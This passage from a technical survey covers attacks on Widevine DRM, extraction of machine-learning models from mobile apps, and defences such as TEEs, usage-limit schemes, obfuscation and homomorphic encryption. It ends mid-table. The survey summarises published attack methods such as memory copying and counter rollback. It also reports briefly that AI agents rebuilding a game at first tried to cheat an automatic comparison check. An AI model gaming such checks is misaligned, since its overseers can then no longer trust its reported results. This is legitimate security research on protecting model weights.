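*Wideshears* (Zhao, 2021) describes the best-documented attack on L1, which obtained the keybox of a Pixel 4 XL from Qualcomm's TEE. The attack exploited two mistakes in the Widevine program inside the TEE, rather than a failure of the TEE's isolation. The program copied video data without properly checking that the copy stayed within the permitted memory, and it revealed the physical addresses of memory that it shared with the rest of the phone. Zhao combined the two mistakes to read and alter the program's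 memory, and so got it to return the whole keybox.

The attack required control of a privileged Android process, which someone who owns the phone can get. Zhao could trigger the first bug within ten minutes but needed days to trigger it reliably. Several plans for reaching the program's memory then failed, and finding one that worked took further days of testing. Nobody had publicly broken into Qualcomm's TEE in the previous five years.

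Zhao obtained the keybox but did not use it to decrypt a film. Patat, Sabt and Fouque later published a program that performs the remaining steps. They say it works for both levels, but they ran it only on L3.

A manufacturer can fix mistakes like these with an update, but the update may not keep attackers out. *Not To Be Trusted* discusses a flaw in a program that handles DRM keys inside the TEE of phones with MediaTek chips. MediaTek patched the flaw, but the phones still accepted the older version of the program. An attacker who controls such a phone can reinstall that version, which still has a valid signature, and exploit the flaw.

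The public record probably understates how often L1 fails, so counting published breaks is a poor way to compare the two versions. Neodyme says it obtained an L1 keybox but does not explain how. Hendi (2025), in *Adventures in Reversing Streaming DRM Systems*, says that hardware DRM keys may be easier to obtain than expected under the right conditions, and blames a series of operational failures by companies. Pirates with a working L1 attack have good reason to keep it secret, since Google could revoke the keys. American copyright law also discouraged research on both levels until regulators widened an exemption in 2018.

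*Now Playing in Plaintext* (Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can take a film or its sound after decryption, without extracting the keys. The researchers ran a hypervisor underneath a PC's operating system and copied audio on its way from the TEE to the sound hardware. This worked on Netflix with Widevine L1 and didn't exploit any programming mistake. Their slides list L1 as having had no known vulnerabilities, which overlooks Zhao's work on phones. They told the vendors in September 2025 and were still waiting for a response in June 2026.

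Roudot and Sabt (2026) intercepted the output of Widevine's software version in desktop browsers, which let them save any protected film with negligible loss of quality. The hacker magazine Phrack has published an attack on the common video encryption format itself, which in principle affects any player that follows the standard.

| Attack | Level | What the attacker obtained | Reported effort | Repair |
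|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, 2019 | L3 | AES key from Chrome on Linux | A few evenings | New version of the software |
| Hadad, 2020 | L3 | RSA key shared by all Windows devices | Not stated | Attack stopped working after seven months |
| Patat and colleagues | L3 | Keybox of a discontinued phone | Long study of the protocol, then an automated search | Patch, but the phone no longer receives updates |
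| Neodyme | L3 | Keybox, and a way to make new ones | Mostly preparation | Would cut off older devices |
| Zhao | L1 | Keybox of one phone | Days for single steps | An update can correct the mistakes |
| Ruytenberg and colleagues | L1 | Audio only, no keys | Not stated | Would require new sound hardware |

The TEE made the keys harder to extract, but a skilled researcher could still get them. It made more difference to how many users a break affected and how easily the break could be repaired. Every Windows user of Chrome shared the key Hadad extracted, whereas the keybox Zhao extracted belonged to a single phone, which Google could block without affecting anyone else. The L3 software must also keep a usable key somewhere in memory that the customer controls, so after each update an attacker can search for it again. An update to the program in the TEE can permanently fix a particular vulnerability,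 provided the phone refuses to run the old version.

### How services live with a breakable level

Streaming services know that L3 is weak but still use it because many PCs and older phones support nothing better. They limit the damage in several ways.

The simplest measure is to send L3 devices lower-resolution video. Patat, Sabt and Fouque could recover at most 960 by 540 pixels through L3, a quarter of the pixels in full high definition. This measure works because all ten apps in *WideLeak* encrypted each resolution with a different key, so the key for the low-resolution video could not decrypt the high-resolution version. Enforcement is looser in browsers. Patat and colleagues mention a public project that obtained high-definition Netflix streams through L3 on a PC by altering the browser's request.

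Google can also revoke a device, for example because it no longer receives security updates. The service makes the final decision, however, and can go on sending keys to a revoked device. Patat and colleagues tested this in about 2021 with their Nexus 5, which had received its last Android version years earlier. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to supply it. The other seven apps, including Netflix, Amazon Prime Video and Hulu, played films on it, and the researchers recovered unprotected copies from six of them. (Amazon's app used its own built-in version of Widevine.)

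They attribute this to a wish to reach more customers. The choice makes sense for a single service, but it weakens protection on everybody's devices because the services gave all subscribers the same content keys for a given film. A pirate can extract the key from the weakest phone a service still supports and use it to decrypt a copy of the film downloaded anywhere, so better protection on newer phones doesn't help at that resolution.

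The third measure is renewal, in which Google replaces the software and its keys, as it did after Hadad's attack. According to Custodio, Google also gives each device vendor its own version of L3, so that breaking one does not immediately break the rest. But Neodyme's work shows that blocking individual keyboxes does not stop somebody who can make new ones, so Google would have to revoke the keys of every vendor that used the old software. Owners of older devices would then lose all access to protected films.

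Widevine also uses licences that expire, but its software version has had trouble enforcing them. Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard*, found a flaw that allowed unlimited viewing and proved that a corrected protocol was secure. But the software also depends on the computer's clock and source of random numbers, and the customer controls both. Roudot and Sabt (2025), in *Narrowbeer*, exploited this to create licences that never expire, without extracting any keys. Other people could then use these licences on their own computers without a subscription. A developer who wants to rent out a model for a month through software alone would face the same problem.

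### Films and model weights

Renewal works for a streaming service because its catalogue keeps changing. Hadad's extension endangered the films that people could stream during those seven months, but not those released afterwards. A film also tends to earn most of its money early, so even a short delay to piracy is worth paying for. Stolen weights, by contrast, keep working after any renewal. They lose commercial value as better models appear, but until then the thief has the full benefit of the training, can adapt the model to new purposes, and can pass it to people the developer would never have supplied.

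A model developer also loses more from a single leak than a film service does. The film service's value is spread over thousands of titles, and a pirate has to request a licence for each one, which gives the service repeated chances to notice and cut off the account. A developer normally delivers a model whole. Splitting the file into a hundred parts with separate keys would not help much, because the customer needs every part to run the model.

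Revocation is still useful before delivery, because a developer can refuse to send the next model to a machine with a known weakness. The developer cannot recall a model already sent. As with video, if ten customers receive the same weights, those weights are only as secure as the least secure of the ten machines, even if each customer has a different decryption key. The seven apps that supplied an outdated phone suggest that a developer might also send weights to a paying customer with old hardware, although the developer would be risking the complete model rather than a low-resolution copy of a film.

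A smaller model is a more useful counterpart to lower resolution. A developer could ship it to devices that offer only software protection and keep the large model for machines with a TEE or for its own servers. This would limit the loss from theft, just as sending only 540-line video to L3 devices does, as long as the small model is good enough to sell and the developer can tolerate losing it.

Weights are in one respect easier to protect than films, because the customer needs only the model's answers and the weights can stay inside the TEE for as long as the model runs. A film must eventually leave the TEE so that the customer can see and hear it, and Ruytenberg and colleagues only had to intercept it as it left. A customer can still try to imitate the model from its answers, but stealing it this way is slower and less exact than copying a file. However, the TEE must hold and run the entire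 model, which is a much larger job than decrypting and decoding a video.

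## Proprietary models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain trained models for tasks such as reading bank cards or comparing a face with an identity document. These models work without a network connection, and the user's pictures can stay on the phone. But the phone's owner receives a copy of the weights with the app, and so has the access of a white-box attacker.

### How many apps protected their models

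*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how developers handled this risk. The researchers downloaded 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software unpacked each app, searched its libraries for the names of machine-learning frameworks and picked out files that were probably models. It then checked for encryption by measuring how random each file's contents were, since encrypted data looks almost completely random, unlike an ordinary model file.

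"Mind Your Weight(s)" found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41 percent) did not encrypt them, so anyone could take the models by downloading the app and unzipping it. On Google Play, 26 percent of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant.

Many of the encrypted models came from specialist suppliers that license the same model to many apps. One model, which checks that the camera is filming a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Stealing such a model avoids a licence fee, which at one supplier was $50,000 to $200,000 a year for offline use. It also lets a fraudster practise fooling the check in private.

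### From encrypted file to readable memory

Most apps that encrypt their models either ship with the encrypted file or download it later. The key is hidden in the app, or the app fetches it at startup, sometimes after a licence check. The app then decrypts the file into memory and passes it to the framework, the software that runs the model. From then on, the weights are unencrypted in ordinary memory.

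Sun and colleagues copied decrypted models from the memory of running apps. They used Frida, a widely available tool that inserts code into a running app, to detect when the app was about to release a large block of memory and copy the block first. The app had already decrypted the model by then, so they didn't need the key or any knowledge of the cipher. They recognised models by typical layer names such as "conv1". If the format was unknown, they looked for a block of the same size as the encrypted file.

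They tried this on 82 apps. In 53, they never got an encrypted model to run, for example because registration required a local bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the other 29, or 62 percent (the paper reports 66). The same models appeared in 347 apps in the collection. The attack was deliberately simple and limited to two hours per app, so the 11 failures are weak evidence that those models were safe.

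Some developers had added further layers of protection. One encrypted each model, then encrypted the archive that held them all. Another ran the model inside encrypted JavaScript. A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the list of input features, so that a thief would not know what to feed it. All three failed because the app had to undo every layer before it could use the model.

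Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for hardware support.

### What later surveys found

The 41 percent figure is several years old, but researchers still cite it. Newer work focuses more on how to extract models than on how many developers protect them.

DeMistify, a tool from 2024, automates model theft. It traces which parts of an app prepare the model's input and interpret its output, then generates scripts that reuse the model together with that code. This form of code lifting saves the thief from working out the input format. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), DeMistify succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent. That figure measures how often the tool could reuse a model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 62 percent that Sun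 and colleagues achieved against encrypted models.

Large companies' models are exposed too. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered the model in SafetyCore, a Google component that detects sensitive images on Android phones, by analysing only the component's files. According to the paper, encrypting the model or downloading it afresh each time would not have helped much, because most frameworks are open source and an attacker with full control of the phone can find the function that loads the model and intercept the weights there. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examines the hundreds of models that Apple ships in its own operating systems. They are in an undocumented format and scattered across dozens of folders. Extracting them requires a firmware image or a jailbroken device, and the study used both.

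A developer can also compile a model into machine code, so that the app contains no recognisable model file. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes REDLC, a tool that recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99 percent accuracy, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends such decompilation to more types of program.

Two overviews are more cautious about how easy theft is. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested published attacks and defences and found that many could not be reproduced, or did worse on real models than their papers reported. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, call model theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and frameworks. But the difficulty they describe is the work of finding and decoding the model, which a patient attacker can do.

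### Hiding the key better

White-box decryption would hinder someone who searches the app's files for a key, but not Sun and colleagues, who copied the weights after decryption.

Tying the key to the phone's security chip adds protection, because the chip can hold a key that software can use but not read. If the developer encrypts the model separately for each phone, a copied file is useless on any other phone, and a leaked key unlocks only that phone's file. The supplier can also count devices and refuse new ones. That would help against a cruder abuse that Sun and colleagues found. In 60 cases, apps from different companies used the same model licence, and one licence appeared in apps from 12 companies.

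The phone's security chip is far too small to run the model, so the decrypted weights still end up in memory that the phone's owner can copy.

### The whole model inside TrustZone

The remaining option is to keep the weights in a TEE while the model runs. Arm's TrustZone divides a phone's processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world for sensitive tasks. Widevine's hardware version decrypts films in the secure world. If the whole model ran there, copying the app's memory would not expose the weights.

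*ASGARD*, a 2025 paper by Moon, Kim and colleagues, explains why running models in the phone's secure world has not caught on. The manufacturer divides the phone's memory between the secure and normal worlds in advance, and usually gives the secure world only 10 to 32 MB. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted were at most 20 MB, so some would fit, but a 4 GB language model is more than a hundred times too large.

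Speed is the other limit. Phones run models quickly because they have a GPU or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for the arithmetic that models use. Manufacturers normally assign these accelerators to the normal world, so a model in the secure world must run on the slower general-purpose processor. Moving an accelerator to the secure world is difficult because its driver, which is often proprietary, does not run on that world's specialised operating system. Some researchers have rewritten the driver or modified the phone's most privileged firmware, which few app developers can do. Others split the model and run part of it on the unprotected accelerator, sometimes in disguised form.

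### ASGARD: a protected virtual machine with an accelerator

Moon and colleagues run the model in a virtual machine instead of the secure world. They build on pKVM, a small hypervisor for Android that controls which memory each virtual machine can access. Android runs with fewer privileges than this hypervisor, so even an attacker who controls the Android kernel cannot read the protected machine's memory.

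pKVM protects only work done on the main processor. ASGARD extends the protection to the NPU, which reads and writes memory directly. The hypervisor takes exclusive control of the hardware that determines which memory each device can access. It assigns the NPU to one virtual machine at a time, and resets the NPU before handing it over so that no weights remain inside. The virtual machine can then use the manufacturer's own driver unchanged.

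The protected virtual machine starts only if the model's provider has signed its software and the phone's bootloader is locked. It proves its identity to the provider with an attestation key, and the provider sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with a key that only it can obtain on that phone, and saves the file in ordinary storage. The device-bound key protects the weights here because they are decrypted only inside the virtual machine, which receives a picture or text from the app and returns an answer.

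Interruptions are the main source of overhead. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it signals the main processor to take over, and each signal forces the phone to leave the protected machine and re-enter it. Moon and colleagues therefore reorder operations so that the unsupported ones run in groups. They measured the effect on a Rockchip processor with six models, averaging the end-to-end results over 1,000 runs.

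| Model | Exits, usual order | Exits, grouped | Added time, usual order | Added time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | 2.62% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

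With grouping, SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster than it did without protection. For MobileNetV1, the total overhead was 2.01 percent, including the time to reassign the NPU. The protected MobileNetV1 ran more than four times as fast as it did with the version of ShadowNet tested for comparison, which sends disguised weights to an unprotected accelerator.

These results are very good, but they are for small models. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, and the text models processed 16 tokens. A language model of several gigabytes would occupy much of a phone's memory while loaded, and the experiments don't show how well ASGARD would work in that case.

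ASGARD's threat model covers an attacker who controls Android and all its apps, including a phone owner who has used a software flaw to gain full privileges. An owner who unlocks the bootloader to install a different operating system cannot start the protected virtual machine at all. Moon and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as inferring the weights from timing. They also have to trust the hypervisor and the privileged software in TrustZone's secure world, which can read all of the normal world's memory, including ASGARD's. They suggest Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as a remedy because it encrypts protected memory and separates it from the secure world, but no phones had it when they wrote.

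### Cheaper reverse engineering

All the software defences in this section rely on making the attacker's work slow and laborious, but AI agents made much of that work easier during 2026.

The clearest evidence comes from hobbyists who rebuild video games' source code from the finished programs. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced its closure in October because AI had broken the community side of the work. Rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several people years. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that the site's founder found AI too expensive for its results earlier in the year, when the code needed a lot of human cleanup. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra work faster, for longer and at lower cost, but still need guidance to write code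 that resembles the original developers' work.

The developer Maurice Heumann used a team of AI agents to rebuild *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the result contains 99 percent of the game's functions, and that 83 percent match the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, or at least $200,000 at metered prices. In the first month, the agents wrote code that was readable but wrong. They made progress only after he added an automatic comparison with the original program, which they at first tried to cheat.

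AI agents can reverse engineer commercial software too. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild the messaging app Slack well enough to add a feature. Intezer still recommends obfuscation, which it says makes reverse engineering harder for AI agents, but it did not publish what its rebuilds cost or how long they took.

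None of these projects tried to steal a model or reported an attack on white-box cryptography. Cheaper reverse engineering changes little for a typical app, since Sun and colleagues could already copy the weights without understanding the program. It matters more for apps with custom formats, unusual frameworks and heavily obfuscated loading code, where the cost of skilled labour was the main protection. A model thief also has the kind of automatic check that Heumann needed, which is to give the app and the stolen copy the same input and compare the answers.

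ASGARD's code is public, but understanding it does not let an attacker read the protected machine's memory. However, agents can also search trusted software for mistakes like those Zhao exploited in Widevine's TEE program, so it helps that ASGARD adds only about 2,200 lines to a 12,000-line hypervisor.

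## The OML proposal and the enforcement of usage limits

ASGARD keeps a model's weights away from the phone's owner, but someone who controls the app around it can still send the model as many inputs as they like. A developer who sells a hundred answers, or wants to refuse certain requests, needs control over each run on someone else's machine. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, sets out what this control would require. Anyone may download the model and run it locally, but it gives useful answers only for inputs the model's owner has approved, so the owner can charge for each one.

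### A permission for every input

A user with an input $x$ first sends the owner $h(x)$. The function $h$ can be a cryptographic commitment, which ties the user to one input without revealing it. If the owner agrees, they use a secret key to compute a permission token,

$$p_x = \sigma(h(x),\, k_{\text{own}}),$$

and send it back. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is a digital signature, which only the owner can produce but anyone can check. The user then gives both $x$ and $p_x$ to the protected model, $M_{\text{oml}}$. With a valid token, its answer has to be very close to the original model's answer, $M(x)$. With an invalid token, the answer has to be far enough off to be of little use. The protection should also add little to the running time.

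Cheng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also obtain $N$ authorized answers. They define security through two games, each with a fresh input $x^*$ for which the attacker has no token. In the extraction game, the attacker must submit a stand-alone model $M'$ before $x^*$ is drawn, and wins if $M'(x^*)$ is close to $M(x^*)$. In the forgery game, the attacker sees $x^*$ and must produce a token that makes $M_{\text{oml}}$ answer it properly. A scheme has extraction resistance or forgery resistance if attackers with realistic computing power rarely win the corresponding game.

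These definitions suit models whose outputs are hard to guess. If a fraud detector classifies 99 percent of payments as legitimate, a one-line program that always outputs "legitimate" wins the extraction game 99 percent of the time.

An owner could try to meet the definitions by putting a signature check in front of the model:

$$M_{\text{oml}}(x,p) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is a valid signature on } h(x) \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

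This signature check resists forgery as well as the signature does, but it does not resist extraction. The program contains the complete model and a separate test that controls whether the model runs. A white-box attacker can find the test and delete it, or call the model directly from another program. A stronger signature would not prevent this, because the attacker never has to forge one.

Cheng and colleagues want the check mixed into the model so thoroughly that removing it would take as many resources as training the model again. One of their proposals scatters parts of the check through the network's layers and then obfuscates the result. They concede that this method isn't provably secure and that a dedicated team would eventually break it.

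Suppose the check produces a factor that multiplies the values in every layer and equals 1 whenever the token is valid. An attacker could start by recording a single authorized run, seeing that every factor is 1, and permanently replacing each factor with that value, however many there are. The owner could make the factors vary with the input, but the program would then have to contain a way to calculate the correct factors from the token, which the attacker could also study.

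### Copying the program before the first run

Asking for permission each time requires a connection to the owner. A hospital might prefer to buy 100 runs in advance and use them on whatever scans it likes, on a machine with no network. The program would then have to do its own counting. It could store a counter that starts at 0, add 1 for each run, and stop at 100. The host can defeat this as follows:

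1. Before the first run, the host copies the program and all its stored data. The counter in the copy is 0.
2. The host runs the program on 100 inputs. The counter reaches 100 and the program stops.
3. The host deletes the program's data and restores the copy, so the counter is 0 again.
4. The host runs another 100 inputs.

With $r$ restorations, the host can get $100(r+1)$ answers, so nine restorations turn a licence for 100 runs into one for 1,000. The host could also put the copy on ten machines and get the 1,000 answers sooner. Restoring takes little work even for a 140 GB model, because the host only has to restore the data that changes between runs.

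Encrypting the usage counter, hiding it among the weights or obfuscating the whole program does not stop the host from resetting the count by restoring an earlier copy. The restored copy is bit-for-bit identical to the original, and a program's behaviour depends only on its code, its stored data and its inputs. On an untrusted machine, all inputs come through the host, including the time and any random numbers. Roudot and Sabt exploited the same dependence on the host when they made Widevine licences that never expire.

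*Quantum one-time programs* (2012) states that software alone cannot limit its own use, because anyone can copy it and run it again. This holds regardless of which mathematical problems are assumed to be hard. To enforce a limit, the developer needs either secure hardware or interaction. This result is separate from the impossibility proof by Barak and colleagues, which concerns what a program's code reveals, because a program can be copied and rerun even if its code reveals nothing.

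With OML's tokens, the usage count stays on the owner's server, where the host cannot reset it to an earlier value. Rerunning an old input with its old token only repeats an answer the user already has. If a language model chooses its words partly at random, the owner would also have to tie each token to the random numbers the model uses. Otherwise, the user could get any number of different answers with one token. The tokens work only if the user cannot remove the token check, and keeping the count on the server does not stop the user from extracting a model without that check.

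### One-time programs

In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) asked how little hardware would be enough to enforce a usage limit. They wanted a program that a user could run on only one input of their choice, learning nothing about the program except the result. They showed that a very simple device, called a one-time memory, suffices. It holds two secret keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$. When the user enters a bit, 0 or 1, the device outputs the corresponding key and destroys itself.

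The rest of the program can be ordinary data, in the form of a garbled circuit. The developer breaks the computation into gates that each combine two bits, and assigns two random keys to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table of encrypted keys, such as this one for a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1:

| First input | Second input | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|
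| 0 | 0 | Output key for 0, encrypted under $A_0$ and $B_0$ |
| 0 | 1 | Output key for 0, encrypted under $A_0$ and $B_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | Output key for 0, encrypted under $A_1$ and $B_0$ |
| 1 | 1 | Output key for 1, encrypted under $A_1$ and $B_1$ |

The developer shuffles the entries and leaves out the first two columns. A user who has one key for each input wire can decrypt exactly one entry, which gives one key for the next gate, and so on to the final answer. The user gets the starting keys from one-time memories, one device for each bit of input. To run a second input that differs in even one bit, they would need the key that the device destroyed, and copying the garbled circuit does not recover it.

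Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to programs that run $k$ times. In the simplest version, a licence for 100 runs would consist of 100 separate one-time programs. Each token from a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 15 bits to encode, so a 128-token prompt needs 1,920 one-time memories and the whole licence needs 192,000.

The garbled tables are a worse problem. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 8 billion multiplications per token. Even if each multiplication took only one gate, with four 16-byte entries, the tables would take up 512 GB per token, and each run would need new ones. Real multiplications take many gates, although better garbling methods make each gate's table smaller.

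The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in the blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) that the device the theory requires also does not exist, which is probably why nobody uses these programs. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* proposes building them from "counter lockboxes", which are already common in phones and cloud services. A lockbox stores a secret behind a passcode and permits a limited number of attempts. Enough lockboxes can replace the one-time memories, but the garbled circuit stays just as large.

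Lianying Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *One-Time Programs made Practical*, used a TEE in two ways. In the first, the TEE runs the program itself and ensures that it runs only once. In the second, the TEE only hands out the keys for a garbled circuit. They found the first better when the developer's secret data is small and the user's input is large, and the second better when the secret data is large and the input is small. A language model has enormous secret weights and a short prompt, which favors the second, but a garbled circuit of that size is impractical, so a developer would have to put the whole model in the TEE.

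### Counters that cannot be turned back

A run counter inside a TEE is still vulnerable to rollback at every restart, because the saved count is on the host's disk. A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase, lets the program detect this. Suppose a program has used 63 of its 100 runs and the hardware counter is at 4,063. The program saves both numbers in an encrypted file, which the host copies. The program then uses the other 37 runs, and the hardware counter reaches 4,100. If the host restores the old file, the program stops because the 4,063 in the file doesn't match the 4,100 in the hardware.

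If the program gives the answer before it raises the counter, the host can cut the power in between and get a run that isn't counted. If it raises the counter first, an honest customer loses a run whenever the machine crashes between the two steps. The program also has to raise the counter for every run, not just check it at startup, because otherwise the host could start two copies from the same valid file and use both.

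The counter has to be on the device itself, and the program has to recognise that device, or the host could substitute another one. Suitable counters can be scarce. The older TPM 1.2, a security chip found in many computers, allowed only one to be used at a time, so trusted software had to derive a separate count for each application from it. A hardware counter also protects only the saved file. While the program runs, the count is held in working memory, and current server processors do not guarantee that a physical attacker cannot restore an older copy of that memory.

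Theory supports the need for hardware that keeps state between uses. Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou (2015), in *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware*, note that ordinary stateless hardware tokens cannot provide one-time memories. A TEE that relies entirely on the host's disk has the same weakness whenever it restarts. The paper also shows that quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, could make up for the missing state. However, quantum information alone is not enough, and a scheme that must deliver fragile quantum states to every customer is no help to a developer today. Any remedy based on a sealed device also depends on the seal, and *Non-Interactive Oblivious Transfer and One-Time Programs from Noisy Quantum Storage* (2024) calls tamper-proof hardware notoriously difficult to design.

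A permission server does not need the hardware counter if the host has a TEE. Each time the program starts, it generates a random number and asks the owner for permission to perform a set number of runs, for example ten. The permission is valid only for that random number. If the host restarts the program, the number changes and the old permission is no longer valid, so there is no saved count to roll back. The customer loses up to ten unused runs per restart and needs a connection for every ten runs.

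The customer's model stops working if the server is down, the owner goes out of business or the network fails. The owner also learns when and how much the customer uses the model, even if the commitments hide the inputs. A protected counter is better for a machine that has to work offline for months. If the customer already has a reliable connection, the server is simpler, and the owner can also use it to stop a customer who breaks the agreement.

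### Would perfect obfuscation be enough?

Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to protect the check without trusting hardware. Their theoretical candidate is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal that the proof by Barak and colleagues does not rule out. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gives the formal definition. If two circuits have the same size and produce the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one has been obfuscated.

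For example, one program might compute $a \times (b + c)$ and another $a \times b + a \times c$, with some idle steps added to make the sizes equal. The obfuscated versions must look alike. Keys, weights and secrets aren't part of the definition, so showing that iO hides a particular secret requires a separate argument.

Cheng and colleagues present such an argument as a theorem. They take the simple signature check from above, have the program return useless noise instead of no answer when the check fails, and obfuscate the whole program. They say the result resists both forgery and extraction if iO exists for the model and the signatures are unforgeable.

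The forgery half of the argument is mostly sound. The obfuscated program behaves like the original, so it computes $M(x^*)$ only if the token passes the check, and an attacker who gets past the check without permission has forged a signature. The argument fails for inputs where the noise happens to be close to the right answer, as it often would be for a yes-or-no classifier.

The extraction half of the argument assumes, without proof, that a second program, $C_1$, exists. It would compute the same function as the original, $C_0$, but its check and model would be inseparable by construction. If an attacker could cut the check out of the obfuscated $C_0$, the same method would have to work on the obfuscated $C_1$, because the two obfuscated programs are indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues call this a contradiction, since the check in $C_1$ cannot be cut out. Without a proof that $C_1$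 exists, it follows only that the attacker succeeds against both programs or against neither.

An obfuscator could satisfy the definition of iO and still leave the model readable. For example, it could search a fixed list of all programs of a given size and output the first one that computes the right function. This would be impossibly slow, but it satisfies the definition perfectly because it turns equivalent programs into the same program. That program could be a signature check followed by a readable model.

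Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. This means that an obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. So if at least one program of that size hides the model, the obfuscated one does too. Such a program may well exist for a large neural network, but this is an additional assumption that Cheng and colleagues neither state nor prove.

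Cryptographers often prove that iO hides a secret by showing that a program without the secret would give the same outputs. This proof does not work here because a valid token exists for every input, even if the attacker cannot find it, so every equivalent program must be able to compute $M$ on all inputs. The theorem also cannot hold for models simple enough to learn from $N$ authorized answers, since an attacker can rebuild them however well the code is hidden. iO also does not prevent the copying attack, so offline limits would still need hardware.

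### What obfuscation costs

Nobody can yet obfuscate a neural network this way. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes obfuscating a program that recognises one secret 16-bit number. The obfuscation took about seven hours on a 32-core machine and produced a 31 GB file, and each run of the obfuscated program took three hours. The security level was 52 bits, low enough for a well-equipped attacker to break by brute force.

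The best-known current attempt at practical indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is Diamond iO, from the Machina iO group at the Ethereum Foundation. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB program. Four bits of input have only 16 possible values, so a table with 16 entries could compute the same function.

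Even that benchmark covers only part of the scheme. According to Suegami's 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the implementation encrypts a built-in key rather than the whole circuit, supports only linear operations in one central step, and omits the stage that turns a more limited kind of obfuscation into iO. The parameters may also be too optimistic for real security. The security proof depends on new mathematical assumptions, and researchers have found attacks on some forms of one of them, though Suegami says the designers can avoid these.

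In the revised version of *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) say that iO "remains far from practical". They removed a major bottleneck and estimate that the improved step is at least $2^{118}$ times faster, but that step makes up less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the estimated time for a complete evaluation. If it took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, or about 30 million billion years. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap listed obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a goal for 2026, while the 128-token prompt above has 1,920 bits.

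### Encrypted weights and the owner's decryption key

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on encrypted numbers, gives the owner a more direct way to keep control. In the version Cheng and colleagues describe, the owner creates a public key and a secret key, encrypts the weights with the public key, and gives the encrypted model to anyone who wants it. A user encrypts an input with the same public key and runs the model on it to get an encrypted answer. The user then sends the answer to the owner with a permission token, and the owner decrypts it only if the token is valid.

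In this design, the user gains nothing by deleting a check or restoring an old copy, because the copy still produces encrypted answers that only the owner can read. The owner's machine decrypts the answers and counts usage.

The owner has to be careful about what they decrypt, because a dishonest user could present a piece of the encrypted weights as the model's answer. A ciphertext in CKKS, the FHE scheme most often used for language models, can hold about 32,000 numbers. If the owner returned every number, a user could obtain an 8-billion-parameter model with about 244,000 such requests, or one for each token of a few long books. Cheng and colleagues describe a proof of correct use as optional, but this attack makes it essential unless the owner reveals very little of each decrypted answer. *Cerium* (2025), a paper on a system for encrypted inference, points out that FHE does not supply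 that proof. Kun (2026), in *updates on heir homomorphic encryption*, describes the corresponding problem for a client that decrypts a result and reports it to a server. The client would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secrets in it, and producing one would take still more time.

The user also loses some privacy, because the owner sees each answer. The user could add a secret random number to the encrypted answer and subtract it after decryption, but then the owner could no longer recognise a suspicious request from the result.

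Speed is the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues estimated that FHE makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and considered it infeasible for complete language models. Researchers have since run such models, but still with long delays. The table gives recent results for Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), which introduces the Themis system; *TurboFHE*, by You, Yang and colleagues (2026); and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, by Park, Park and colleagues.

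| Source | Hardware | Time to process 128 encrypted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | One H100 | About 366 seconds |
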